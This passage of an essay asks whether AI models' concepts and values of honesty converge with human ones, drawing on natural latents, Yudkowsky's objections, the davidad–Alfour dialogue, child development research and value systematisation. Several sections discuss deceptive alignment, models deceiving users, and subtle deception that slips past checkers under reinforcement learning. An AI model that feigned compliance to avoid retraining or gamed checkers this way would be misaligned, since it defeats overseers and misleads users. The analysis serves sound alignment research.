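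So far this is a claim about the world, and a learner might not use the abstractions it describes. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (Filan, 2022), Wentworth makes a further claim, which he calls non-trivial, that selection shapes the inside of a system to reflect the abstractions outside it. By selection he means both evolution and the training that adjusts a neural network's weights. The bacterium *E. coli*, which he discusses in the same interview for a different purpose, is a good illustration. It swims towards sugar, although its readings of the sugar around it are very noisy. The cell adds phosphate groups to a sensor molecule whenever it detects sugar and removes them at a steady rate, so their number stays high while the concentration is rising and falls back when it levels off. If the trend is upward, the cell keeps swimming; if not, it tumbles and sets off in a random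 direction. Natural selection has given the cell an internal quantity that tracks whether the sugar concentration is rising, and a robot built to seek sugar would need something that did the same job.

A commenter replying to Wentworth's readers on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* guesses that the world has such summaries mainly because of locality, meaning that things directly affect only what is near them in space and time. If so, a universe with very different physics but the same locality would still give rise to many of our high-level concepts, including those of minds and reasoning. Another commenter suspects that conservation laws matter too. If objects could vanish without a trace, an observer could infer less about what happened elsewhere from what reaches them.

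The everyday evidence for convergence is fairly good. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is too few to pick out one meaning from all the conceivable ones, so the baby must have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word. The paper also cites neural networks that contain recognisable human concepts, and separately trained networks that engineers have merged with some success. This evidence doesn't require every concept to be equally natural. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* treats naturalness as a matter of degree, with a concept being more natural if efficient learning algorithms favour it more strongly. "Temperature" could then rank very high and "honesty" lower.

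These observations are hard to turn into a guarantee because of an old argument by W. V. O. Quine that two theories can make exactly the same predictions and still give completely different accounts of what exists. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem identifies a class of concepts that avoid this problem.

### Alice, Bob and the theorem

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Each model contains observables, which the agents can check, and *latents*, which are hidden variables that an agent posits to explain the observables. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but they may disagree about everything else, and their latents may have nothing obvious in common. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent, Λ, is a function of Bob's latents, whatever those are. If it is, the values of Bob's latents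 are enough to work out the value of hers.

The first condition, *mediation*, applies to both agents. A latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent of each other given its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Rolls of a loaded die are an example. Early rolls help predict later ones only because they give information about the loading, so they don't help someone who already knows how the die is loaded.

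The second condition is *redundancy*. A latent is redundant if an observer can work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, just as you can tell a bicycle's colour from any of several small patches of a photograph. Wentworth and Lorell allow the observer to be slightly unsure, requiring only that H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε for some tolerance ε. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is zero if the observer knows the answer, and one if the answer depends on a fair coin toss they haven't seen.

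A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Once the temperature is known, the exact state of the molecules in one chunk provides almost no information about the molecules in a distant one, so temperature also mediates.

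The central result is that a mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose Bob's latents have some fixed value. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so whatever Alice computes from X₁ is independent of whatever she computes from X₂. But Λ is redundant, so she can compute it from either variable and get the same answer. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, just as two separately tossed coins will always match only if each always lands the same way up. Λ therefore has only one possible value once Bob's latents are fixed, which makes it a function of them. Wentworth and Lorell explain the same idea in terms of information, saying that whatever X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through the mediator, so the mediator must contain it.

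A natural latent is therefore sufficient for Alice's guarantee. It is also necessary, because the assumptions place so few restrictions on Bob's latent. He could use X₁ itself, because once X₁ is known, it has no remaining uncertainty that could correlate with X₂. Alice's guarantee must hold in that case, so Λ must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Λ must be a function of X₂ as well. This makes Λ redundant, and it already had to mediate between X₁ and X₂, so it is a natural latent. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same two observables, each latent therefore determines the other, and the two differ only in how the agents label the values.

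The result survives small errors, and Wentworth and Lorell work out one case in numbers. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which for a coin is just the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches usually give the same one: someone who has seen only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. Almost all of that comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so about 6 per cent of coins are too close to call, and for those the median is worth about one bit. The theorem then bounds the uncertainty about the median, for someone who knows the bias, by

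ε_med + 2ε_red = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

where ε_med is the error in mediation and ε_red the error in redundancy.

Natural latents do not always exist. For two observables, an exact one exists only if there is some quantity that each observable determines and that accounts for everything they have in common. Even when Alice's natural latent exists, the theorem shows only that Bob's own latents determine it, not that he will use it. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons why different minds would often use natural latents anyway. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so a system that has to make its predictions through a channel with limited capacity benefits from keeping it and dropping the rest. It is also the largest redundant summary, so a system that cannot rely on any single input benefits from tracking it.

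### A habit of lying and a single remark

Wentworth and Lorell do not apply their conditions to honesty, but a hypothetical case shows how they might apply. Let Alice be today's model and Bob its more capable successor. X₁ and X₂ are two long transcripts of the same speaker, made months apart, and Λ records whether the speaker habitually lies, as half of all speakers in the example do. Either transcript alone reveals the answer with 99 per cent accuracy. The uncertainty that remains after reading one of them is

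−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

compared with one bit before reading either. The habit is therefore nearly redundant, and if the transcripts have nothing else in common it is nearly a natural latent. Real transcripts of one speaker would also share a dialect and some favourite topics, so a full mediator would have to include those too. But this doesn't weaken the guarantee for the habit, because only Bob's latents need to mediate. If they do, they leave at most about 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the habit, and a guess based on them would be wrong in at most 8 per cent of cases.

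A settled habit such as lying suits the theorem because it lasts from one transcript to the next, while a speaker's mood usually changes. In another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, a system conserves one component of its state and, over a long enough time, scrambles the rest. The conserved component is then approximately a natural latent between the system's earlier and later states.

Single remarks are different because they may leave no other evidence of the speaker's intention. Mary answered John's question truthfully and meant to mislead him, but perhaps only her state of mind at that moment settles what she meant. If nothing she does later depends on her intention and nobody else noticed it, there is no second observable from which to infer it, and Bob could match all of Alice's predictions without representing it. Many deceptions do leave evidence in several places. A misleading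 sales letter, for example, may leave behind earlier drafts and a string of complaints. But a value of honesty has to govern individual acts, and a deceiver would prefer the acts that leave the least evidence.

The theorem also doesn't help in choosing between the two readings of honesty that the training labels left open. A long transcript can show whether a speaker often says literally false things and whether she often tries to leave people with false beliefs. Both habits may be redundant, in which case Bob's latents determine both, and naturalness doesn't favor either reading.

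### How far the guarantee reaches

A function of Bob's latents can be extremely complicated. Bob may use the whole first transcript as his latent, so he could also be Wentworth's quantum-field machine. That machine's description of a speaker would determine whether she habitually lies, just as a list of every molecule's speed determines the temperature of a gas. So the theorem doesn't rule out the pessimists' worry that a translation might be too long for training to get right. Only the informal argument about narrow channels counts against that worry, and it is only as strong as the pressure on a real model to be economical.

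A larger difficulty is that the theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but more capable models are a concern because they predict better. Suppose Alice believes that people who lie at work also lie at home, so that a transcript from either place reveals the same habit. Bob has found that lying depends mostly on the setting, and that one transcript often shows lying when the other does not. The habit is redundant in Alice's model but not in Bob's, so the guarantee does not apply. The theorem allows for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not for disagreement about the observables.

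General relativity replaced Newton's theory of gravity, but it has to agree with Newton's theory in the ordinary conditions where that theory worked. Wentworth and Lorell argue more generally that if an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the latents of the new theory explain all the interactions between those parts, then the old theory's natural latents over those parts will carry over. Scientists could use this to check whether their concepts are likely to survive a theory that nobody has thought of yet. For honesty, this suggests that the successor has to share our expectations only about enough of the observables that reveal a liar, and that those expectations have to be correct already. Ordinary judgement probably meets that standard for a notorious swindler, but is much less likely to meet it for the screening leaflet or for Mary.

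The theorem also covers only what someone could compute from the model's picture of the world, not what motivates the model. That picture can be perfectly translatable even if the model's aversion to deceit is tied to an outdated representation of deceit, or if the model has no such aversion.

### Concepts that depend on the thinker

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that how much minds' concepts overlap depends on the kind of concept. Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* quotes an earlier text in which Yudkowsky called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky allows for some overlap in concepts that serve purely to predict the natural world, such as electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts to do with actions and what things are useful for, and much less in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the internals of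 the mind using them.

Yudkowsky's example is "easy to understand". Easiness depends on how much effort a particular mind needs to understand something, and is not a property of the environment. An AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them, with no general category that matches the human one. Yudkowsky adds that a match would not astonish him. But he thinks most people don't notice when a definition starts to depend on their own minds, because they project the boundary onto the world. He counts human values and *corrigibility*, an AI's disposition to let people correct it, as heavily reflective.

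Other commenters wondered whether values are reflective in this sense. A biologist can describe what an animal values without sharing its feelings, and one commenter thought he could in principle learn to predict the ethics of an intelligent alien species without the machinery he uses to reflect on himself. Another argued that efficient models of anything closely tied to human behaviour will include human values as fairly explicit variables. Knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps to predict the mistakes students will make on it. Similarly, a model can better predict how people will argue over a borderline lie if it represents what they are trying to express. The same commenter saw little reason to expect an AI's own values to be related to these variables.

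Yudkowsky has a second, independent doubt. Even if a fairly short translation from human concepts to the AI's exists, he doubts that machine learning can reliably aim an AI at the target its builders choose. He guessed that this accounted for most of his disagreement with Wentworth. Wentworth replied that it probably did not, because he doesn't expect that kind of training to aim an AI reliably either. His hopes rest on other methods, such as Retargeting the Search, a proposal in which developers would find the part of a trained AI that searches for plans and change what it searches for. Natural abstractions matter to such a method because developers can only redirect the search to a concept they can find inside the AI. So the best-known defender of convergence does not claim that post-training makes a model honest, and anyone who accepts the hypothesis and relies on ordinary post-training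 needs a separate argument that it does.

About a year and a half later, Wentworth returned to the objection about reflective concepts and mostly conceded it. He wrote that an AI would of course not use "easy to understand" internally as a person does, but it might still need the concept "easy for a human to understand" to predict humans. Different minds might converge on that concept, though he was not confident of this. It would be a concept about people, as an ornithologist's concept of a mating call is about birds. Developers could perhaps still use it, as long as they did not expect the AI to care about it automatically. He added that he first wants a strong AI to do hard science and engineering, where reflective concepts should hardly matter. He had also come to suspect that corrigibility is not reflective. Yudkowsky had explained it by asking how an AI would want a second AI to behave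 if it were building one and knew that it was prone to error. That description is very reflective, but Wentworth thinks the behaviour itself might have a simpler one.

### Is honesty such a concept?

On the traditional definition, whether a speaker lied depends on what she believed and intended. When a model judges whether Mary lied to John, Mary's beliefs and intentions are part of the model's environment, and the judgment need not depend on the model's own makeup. For judging other people, then, honesty looks closer to "electron" than "easy to understand" does, because representing other people's beliefs helps a model predict well.

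The case for convergence is weaker at the boundary of the concept of honesty. People excuse a servant who says that Madam is not at home when she is, yet they object to bald-faced lies that deceive nobody. These judgments probably depend on human social instincts and custom. One reader of Wentworth's early work on abstraction made this point about justice, arguing that a concept is likely to be natural if it depends mostly on the thing it describes. That is more plausible for trees than for justice, even if game theory yields something that resembles justice. Honesty seems to be partly natural in the same way. Any group of agents that trade information benefits from distinguishing reliable reports from unreliable ones, but nothing similar would lead them all to excuse the servant's polite lie. As Wentworth's reply suggests, a capable model could still learn this exception by learning about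 people.

When a model judges whether its own statements are honest, the definition refers to the model's own beliefs and intentions. A person can apply to herself the concepts she uses for others because she is built like them. A language model may have a spread of probabilities instead of a belief, and it may have no single state that functions as an intention. Yudkowsky's objection applies fully to this case, which is the one developers train for. Post-training aims to keep the model itself from deceiving, which is different from making it good at catching human liars.

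A model could work around the gap by applying its concept of human honesty to itself and asking whether people would call its statement honest if they knew everything about how it was produced. That would preserve much of what the trainers meant. But this question is close to asking what the labellers will say. It differs in assuming full knowledge of how the statement was produced, and nobody has ever made a judgement with that knowledge, so no training label records one.

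### Have recent models already converged on Good?

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, makes a much bolder claim in *Dialogue*, a 2026 exchange with Gabriel Alfour. He thinks, and Alfour disputes, that there is a natural abstraction of Good. He also thinks that leading language models came to grasp it somewhere between GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) and Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, late 2025). Before that, he says, models merely mirrored human values. He still believes that strategic ability can exist without moral ability, as in a chess program. But in practice, he argues, the most efficient way to become capable is to learn practically all human concepts and then "correct" them by finding more coherent explanations. He concludes that alignment is much easier than he used to think. In another dialogue, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important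 actions*, Vals reports that davidad now finds it unlikely that language models scaled up to superintelligence would kill everyone.

Alfour holds that neither people nor language models have discovered a natural concept of Good. In his view, human morality works tolerably well close to ordinary experience and fails badly outside it. He thinks anyone who had found the concept should be able to say which constitutions are strictly better than others, or what someone with unilateral power over everyone else ought to do. He does not see language models helping with such questions.

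Early in *Dialogue*, Alfour argues against davidad that models regularly lie to him or try to deceive him when nothing justifies it. Davidad agrees that models often try to deceive their users and that this is bad, but he replies that understanding a concept differs from acting on it reliably. A student who understands differentiation still makes mistakes in an exam, but they are different mistakes from those of a student who doesn't, and more practice is more likely to correct them. He blames part of the deception on the hostile instructions that companies give their models, which are full of capitalised warnings about critical errors. He later adds that reinforcement learning on programming tasks has taught models to associate coding with amorality.

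Davidad's defence could be tested. If he is right, deception should be concentrated in settings such as coding, and a little more training there should reduce it in settings the training never covered. If deception is spread evenly, or if each case needs its own correction, the comparison with the student fails. Without such a test, the defence is compatible with almost any amount of lying, since every lie can count as a slip by a model that understands honesty.

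The evidence davidad offers instead is thin. His confidence returned over a year of talking to language models about the subject, and he admits that this ought to make some people suspicious. He thinks that question-and-answer benchmarks do not capture the abstraction at all, and that people with more than a thousand hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. Alfour replies that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the wording of the prompt, and that the answers people draw out tend to reflect their own psychology. Long conversations also change the person having them. Davidad describes his claim as a prediction and compares it with an earlier one of his that rested on "vibes" before anyone could measure it. Alfour would give some weight to impressions formed by placing models in many real moral situations and classifying what they did, but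 davidad did not form his that way.

Davidad also cites experiments in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour made it behave badly in general. He takes them as evidence that models can generalize both good and bad norms from a narrow setting to a broad one. Alfour gives them almost no weight. The experiments suggest that models connect one kind of misconduct with others, but a model that had only learned which acts *people* group together as bad would behave the same way.

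Alfour's most important objection is that a model can understand our understanding of Good more easily than it can understand Good. Davidad compares Good with integration in mathematics. The concept of an integral is simple, but working one out takes many unrelated tricks, and aliens would probably have most of the same ones. Alfour answers that if morality were like that, there would by now be a canonical definition and whole classes of moral problems with agreed solutions. Davidad points to the rights to life and property, the rule of law and progress on animal welfare, and notes that mathematicians found the area of a circle many centuries before they formalised the integral. Alfour is not persuaded, because those rights come with so many qualifications that he doubts anyone understands them. He suspects that "Good" combines several things that only human minds group together.

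The objection is weaker for honesty than for Good. Trainers want a model to value roughly the human understanding of honesty, so a model that had learned only that understanding would have learned most of what they wanted. Davidad's own position may be a bigger problem for trainers. He says that the natural abstraction of Good includes being a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, but that it contradicts that role in many places, for example when the user is wrong. Capable models might then all "correct" the concept they learned from people in the same way, and a value attached to the corrected concept could depart from the trainers' labels in every model at once.

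## The view that the value improves along with the concept

Learning more about honesty could make a model honest in the way its trainers wanted. If the value depends on a concept in the model's picture of the world, and the model comes to understand how true statements can mislead, its aversion to dishonesty will start to cover misleading truths, even if nobody trained it on them. This view requires only that one model's concept of honesty improves as the model learns and that the value follows the concept, not that all capable minds share the same concepts.

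One commenter on Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023), an essay on how an AI's values might change as it learns, gives the example of sending money to a friend. You have two account numbers, one of which belongs to a stranger. You are about to pay into the first account when you realise that your friend's is the second, so you use that one instead. You have learned where the money should go, but you want the same thing as before.

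### Goals that are stored and goals that point

The usual account of how a goal could depend on a model's knowledge in this way comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They describe how a trained system that searches for plans might come to have the goal its training rewards. Training could *internalise* the goal, writing it into the system separately from what the system knows about the world. Or the system could learn about the goal as part of its picture of the world, and training could adjust its objective to "point to" that knowledge.

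The two kinds of goal differ when the system learns something new. Hubinger and colleagues note that a system with an internalised goal has no incentive to revise it in the light of new information, so the stored version has to be right from the start. A goal that points to a concept can take in new information as it arrives. Testers could look for this difference by teaching a model something about how people are misled, such as how badly readers misjudge a "25 per cent" reduction in risk stated without the baseline risk, and then checking whether the leaflets it writes change.

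Pointing to a goal takes a shorter description inside the system than spelling the goal out, because the system can work out the details from its surroundings, but this takes computation every time it runs. The system must also already have some model of the goal. Evolution could not have pointed early humans at spreading their genes, since nothing they saw would have let them infer that DNA existed, so they evolved a liking for food and a dislike of pain instead. Language models, however, acquire a concept of honesty in pretraining, before post-training begins. Post-training therefore seems more likely to produce a pointer to that concept than a separate copy, which would duplicate something the network already contains, though this is a guess about what is easier to learn in training.

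A pointer might still refer to the wrong thing. In the scheme of Hubinger and colleagues, it refers to whatever training rewards, which may differ from what the programmers intended. A model that understood its raters better would then match their verdicts more closely, including the mistaken ones. The paper also describes a cleaning robot whose goal is to reduce the total amount of stuff in existence and which wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. The robot cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists. This more accurate picture of the world ends the good behaviour, because the goal was always wrong and the false belief had hidden that.

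A system might also learn exactly what its trainers reward and comply only to keep training from changing its real goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. It requires, among other things, a goal that extends beyond the current round of training and an expectation that the threat of modification will eventually end. When these conditions hold, Hubinger and colleagues think training can produce deception in more ways than it can produce a sound goal, although they call their analysis speculative. The early grasp of honesty that makes it possible to point a language model at the concept would also make this pretence possible. Trainers therefore can't infer from a model's improving understanding of honesty that its value is improving too.

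### Diamonds and bicycles

Yudkowsky seems to have once been fairly hopeful that values would survive a change of concepts. In the comments on Wentworth's post about his disagreement with Yudkowsky, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recalled thinking the problem was hard and absolutely critical, while Yudkowsky expected work on AI capabilities to solve it along the way. Yudkowsky reportedly argued that the concept of carbon atoms in diamond is stable, and that "you don't forget how to ride a bike". The commenter wasn't sure whether Yudkowsky still thought so.

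Carbon is a favorable example for this view. Chemists could identify carbon long before anyone knew about protons. When physicists found that every carbon atom has six protons, they gave a more exact account of the same substance. The new account also settled cases that nobody had thought to ask about. A carbon-13 atom is heavier than an ordinary carbon atom, but it still counts as carbon because it has six protons. Someone in 1800 who wanted to own diamonds, which are made of carbon, would have had no reason to want something else after learning about the protons.

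No known property determines what counts as honesty in the way that the number of protons determines which element an atom is. With a better theory of how people form beliefs, a model could explain much more about how Mary's answer affected John, but it might still be unable to determine whether to call her dishonest. The hopeful view is therefore strongest where the trainers' concept referred to something definite that they had described badly. Human development is an example of a less clear-cut case.

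### What children mean by a lie

Writers who reason from how people acquire values within a lifetime, including proponents of shard theory, point out that ordinary learning rarely destroys what people care about. Shard theory describes a mind's motives as many separately learned parts. A man who loves a friend will still love him after learning that the friend is made of cells and the cells of atoms. The commenter who wrote about bank accounts uses a similar case but adds two conditions: the man must already have an accurate picture of his friend as a person, and what he learns must not bring his love into conflict with something else he values. Ngo accepted the claim with these conditions but thought that real agents seldom meet them, since every agent's picture of the world is incomplete. Honesty does not reliably meet either condition, because its boundaries are unclear and it can conflict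 with other goals, such as closing a sale.

Children's ideas about lying are a closer comparison, because the concept itself changes. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who began this research, reported in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932) that younger children call any false statement a lie, including an honest mistake. By his account, they require an intention to deceive only from around age ten. Peterson, Peterson and Seeto (1983) found a similar trend when they showed children and adults videotaped stories of deliberate lies and innocent errors.

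To learn whether people define a lie by the statement's truth or by the speaker's state of mind, researchers vary the two separately. Peterson (1995), in *The Role of Perceived Intention to Deceive in Children's and Adults' Concepts of Lying*, asked 89 children aged five to eight and 87 adults to judge cartoon stories that varied in this way. Strichartz and Burton (1990), in *Lies and Truth*, compared 150 people in five groups, from nursery school to adulthood. Their results suggest that people gradually develop a prototype of a lie, a typical case against which they compare others.

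Later work puts much of the change earlier than Piaget did. *When Honesty Meets Modesty* reports that children reliably tell lies from truth by age four, and Kim and Song, in a Korean paper on three- and four-year-olds' understanding of lies, cite evidence that three-year-olds can already tell a lie from a mistake. The age seems to depend on how researchers test for it. Mascaro and Morin (2015), in *Epistemology for Beginners*, describe six studies of 140 children aged two to five. Children under five find it hard to treat what someone tells them as false, but three-year-olds can already recognise that a belief or an assertion does not match the world. The parts of the adult concept may be in place well before children use the word "lie" as adults do.

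### What happened to the disapproval

*Children's categorization and evaluation of different types of lies and truths* tested 72 children aged four, eight and eleven. The older ones were more likely than the four-year-olds to class false statements as lies and true ones as truths, but every age group judged lying to be worse than telling the truth. If the children had disapproved only of a fixed list of cases, their disapproval should have stopped matching their concept of lying as that concept changed, and there is no sign that it did.

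An experiment by Wimmer, Gruber and Perner (1984) complicates this account. They told young children about a speaker who had been misled and passed on the falsehood in good faith. Many of the children said that he had lied, but still judged him by his good intentions. Their moral judgement already tracked intention, so it didn't need to change when they learned the adult meaning of "lie". This suggests that a value need not follow a badly drawn category, but it's weaker evidence that improving a concept improves the value attached to it, because the value may have been attached to something else. *Ah Motiva 2* claims that a human value is not one concept or one plan, in which case a child's dislike of lying may never have been about a single concept.

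The children's moral judgements also developed. *When Honesty Meets Modesty* cites a study in which American children aged three to thirteen blamed people less for unintentional falsehoods than for deliberate lies, and the older children gave more weight to a speaker's harmless intention. McGill University's *The truth about lying* (2016) reports that the psychologist Victoria Talwar and her team found that young children judge truth and lies in black and white, while older ones consider whether the words will harm somebody. In the study of 72 children, the children judged white lies to be the least serious kind.

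Most adults would call this progress, but AI developers might not. Anthropic forbids Claude from telling even a white lie about an unwanted gift. If a model's honesty matured the way a child's does, the model would end up with a laxer standard than its developers want.

A better concept of lying does not reliably make a child honest either. In a 2013 review of two decades of research, Kang Lee concluded that children start to lie in the preschool years and become more convincing with age, and that their growing understanding of other minds plays a central part. Some courts require child witnesses to show that they understand what a lie is, on the assumption that those who do are more likely to tell the truth. *Children's conceptual knowledge of lying and its relation to their actual behaviors* reports little evidence for that assumption. A child who knows what misleads people can use that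 knowledge to avoid misleading them or to lie more convincingly.

### Corrections from other people

Parents, teachers and friends help children refine their concept of lying. They object when a child lies, excuse honest mistakes, and show by example when a polite untruth is acceptable. If children need this steady correction to keep disapproving of the right things, the human case is weak evidence about a model that goes on learning after its honesty training has ended.

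However, the correction children receive is inconsistent. In Neuroscience News' *Would We Lie To You*, Talwar observes that parents often tell children that lying is always bad while telling white lies themselves to make life easier. Children still grow up with a usable concept. Part of that concept may also develop with little correction. *When Honesty Meets Modesty* separates an intentional component of lying, which concerns what the speaker is trying to make someone believe, from a conventional one, which concerns the lies a culture tolerates. A child or a model that gets better at predicting people has to learn about their intentions anyway. The customs are more arbitrary, and a model would have to learn them from text or feedback.

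This reply works for the concept but only partly for the value. Predicting people can teach a model what an intention to deceive is, but it can't by itself make the model averse to having one. The children in these studies had people correcting their conduct as well as their vocabulary, so nobody knows what would have happened to their disapproval of lying if their conduct had gone uncorrected.

### Learning that serves another purpose

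A concept can improve for one purpose and get worse for another. Suppose a government protected "fish" from overhunting when most people counted whales as fish. Biologists later reclassified whales as mammals, which was better biology. If the law's meaning followed the biologists' concept, the law would stop protecting whales, even though the reasons for protecting them had not changed. Similarly, a model trained to predict complaints might refine its category of misleading letters until it covered exactly the letters that customers notice are misleading. The new category would predict complaints better than the old one, but it would leave out the most successful deceptions.

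A defender can reply that learning a new distinction doesn't delete the old one. Anyone can still talk about "animals that people hunt at sea". Similarly, Ngo expects much more capable systems to model the world with concepts at many scales, as people do, rather than only low-level ones. The concept the trainers meant would then probably remain available. But something must still keep the value attached to that concept when a neighbouring one predicts better, and the mechanism of pointing doesn't do that.

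Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, creates a more direct pressure. Suppose a model earns a reward for each sale and a penalty whenever a checker finds its letter dishonest. It can avoid the conflict by writing plainer letters or by coming to classify the profitable letters as honest. The second way loses no sales. The agents in *Trilemma* that argued themselves out of their doubts reached a similar result within a single task.

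Young children show a mild version of the same tendency. In *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*, Chinese four- and five-year-olds were more inclined to see an untrue statement as the truth when it benefited both sides than when it benefited only the speaker. The situation had a moderate effect on how they classified statements (a partial eta squared of 0.14, meaning it accounted for roughly 14% of the otherwise unexplained variation) and a much larger effect on moral approval (0.48). The five-year-olds identified untrue statements more precisely than the four-year-olds, but age and situation did not interact significantly, so there was no clear sign that a sharper concept reduced the bias.

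An independent check can penalise a model for drawing the boundary of honesty where it is convenient. Suppose a misleading letter earns one point more in sales than a plain one, and a letter caught misleading loses five points. Misleading then raises the expected reward only if checkers catch fewer than one such letter in five. But an average catch rate well above that can hide a kind of deception that is still rewarded. If checkers catch 90 per cent of crude deceptions and 5 per cent of subtle ones, and the two are equally common, they catch almost half overall. The expected penalty is 4.5 points for a crude deception but only 0.25 for a subtle one, so subtle deception still gains 0.75 points a letter. Training would push the model to avoid the crude kind and keep the subtle kind, and a concept of honesty that ruled out only the crude kind would fit the rewards very well.

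### When honesty becomes a special case

Ngo worries about a change that could happen even if a model understood honesty perfectly. He calls it value systematisation, and defines it as learning to represent one's earlier values as examples or special cases of a simpler and broader value. The clearest human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate moral intuitions with a concern for welfare. Someone might begin by valuing honesty for its own sake, become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only for its results, and start lying whenever that is useful. Their concept of a lie could stay the same throughout.

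According to Ngo, systematisation balances simplicity against *conservatism*, which means preserving existing values and goals. He thinks early AI systems with values such as obedience, honesty and curiosity might behave acceptably at first but later systematise those values in a way that weakens the good ones. The desires to appear trustworthy and to form emotional connections with people might both turn into a desire for influence over them. New situations might trigger the change, much as a politician who promised to govern well may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

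One commenter asked why an agent that values three things for their own sake would rewrite itself to value a fourth thing that summarises them, since it would gain nothing by doing so. At most it would use the summary as a shortcut and check from time to time that the shortcut still served the original three. The commenter thinks people come to value the shortcut for its own sake because they lose track of which things they valued and which was the shortcut, and that an ideal agent would not.

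Ngo replied that the original values are often too poorly defined to refer back to. Before an agent systematises its values, it may have no answer to what counts as lying or what to do when two rules clash. It can keep its old values and accept that they leave many cases undecided, or adopt simpler ones that settle more cases but may differ greatly from the old ones. This complicates the hopeful view, because the process that sharpens the value by settling what counts as lying may also reduce honesty to a means to some other end.

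Refining a concept can also make it more complex. Another commenter compared moral skill to chess, where players' rules become more detailed and allow more exceptions as the players improve. A mind that faces a conflict between honesty and kindness could decide the case and adjust both concepts slightly in response, without ever subordinating one to the other. In chess, a bad exception eventually loses games, which gives players a final test. Honesty has to be tested by other people's reactions instead, so this reply also depends on continued feedback.

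Ngo doubts that AI systems will systematise as much as people do. He argues that human brains face much tighter limits on size and data than artificial networks do, so people need simple values more. Even people mostly systematise their morals and not their taste in food. Training by small adjustments to the weights also tends to change a network's values slowly. He calls the idea very speculative and says that some systematisation would be welcome. In the running example, "leave people with accurate beliefs" is a simpler principle that explains why Mary misled John and why the servant at the door did not mislead the caller. A model that systematised its scattered aversions into that principle would have improved. If it then moved to "leave people with whatever beliefs are best for them", it would have lost the value, even though this second step simplifies in much the same way as the first.

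### Feedback while the concept changes

Within a single conversation no trainer is present, so the model has to use what it already knows to extend its concept to new cases. It may also get feedback from the user, who can be wrong or have something to gain. A seller who insists that the letter isn't dishonest is correcting the model in the same form a trainer would. If the model accepted every such correction, users could easily argue it out of the value, so it needs some sense of whose corrections to accept and when.

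As further training changes a model's concept of honesty, the value has to stay linked to that concept. If the network's representations change slowly, frequent feedback would keep each repair to the link small, because the concept would have changed only a little since the last round. A developer who trains a model on sales and programming for months and returns to honesty at the end may need to make a much larger repair. The feedback also has to include cases that count as honest under one version of the concept but not the other, since familiar cases would be judged the same under both. Experiments are needed to show whether honesty survives such training in practice.

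The next generation of a model doesn't inherit an improved concept unless somebody records what the old model learned. Developers could ask the old model to identify the 20 dialogues on which the readings of honesty differ and explain the difference, then label the dialogues themselves. They could also let the old model label new dialogues directly, which would take less work but would pass on any convenient boundary it had learned for honesty.

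All of this relies on a corrector who can tell when something is wrong. Children learn from adults who usually know more than they do and often find out what really happened, but a capable model may have to learn from people who know less than it does. Suppose two models each summarize ten thousand pages of a company's records in two pages for a manager, who has no time to read the records and rates each summary on how clear and complete it seems. One model counts leaving out an embarrassing fact as dishonest, and the other doesn't. The manager can reward the first for including the fact only if someone else finds that the second left it out, and until then the second may well receive the better rating.

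## The view that new cases call for a decision, not a discovery

Suppose two copies of one language model work for the same manufacturer. Engineers tell the first copy that a heater has a fault. The second copy, which has no access to that conversation, tells a customer that it knows of no faults. It is hard to say whether the model lied, because people formed their idea of a lie by dealing with speakers who have one memory each. Someone who thinks concepts converge or improve with learning would expect a good enough model to find the answer. On another view, past use of the word "honest" may not determine an answer, so somebody has to decide how the word will apply from now on.

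### Open texture

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of *open texture* in his article "Verifiability" (1945). He asks what we should say about a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but later grows gigantic, or comes back to life after dying. Our rules for the word "cat" don't settle whether it is a cat, because nobody who taught or learned the word had such a creature in mind. Scientific words have the same gap, since a substance might pass every chemical test for gold and yet give off a new kind of radiation.

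Waismann distinguishes open texture from vagueness. "Heap" is vague in ordinary use, and a rule about the number of grains would fix that. "Gold" is hardly vague in ordinary use, but it still has open texture, because no set of rules can provide for every possible case. Trainers who write a rule for answers like Mary's remove some vagueness. They could add a rule for the two copies once they had thought of them, but there would be further cases they hadn't thought of. People have managed without a ruling on Waismann's fanciful cats, but rulings are more likely to be needed for a capable model, because its own abilities create new cases.

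### What Newton meant by "mass"

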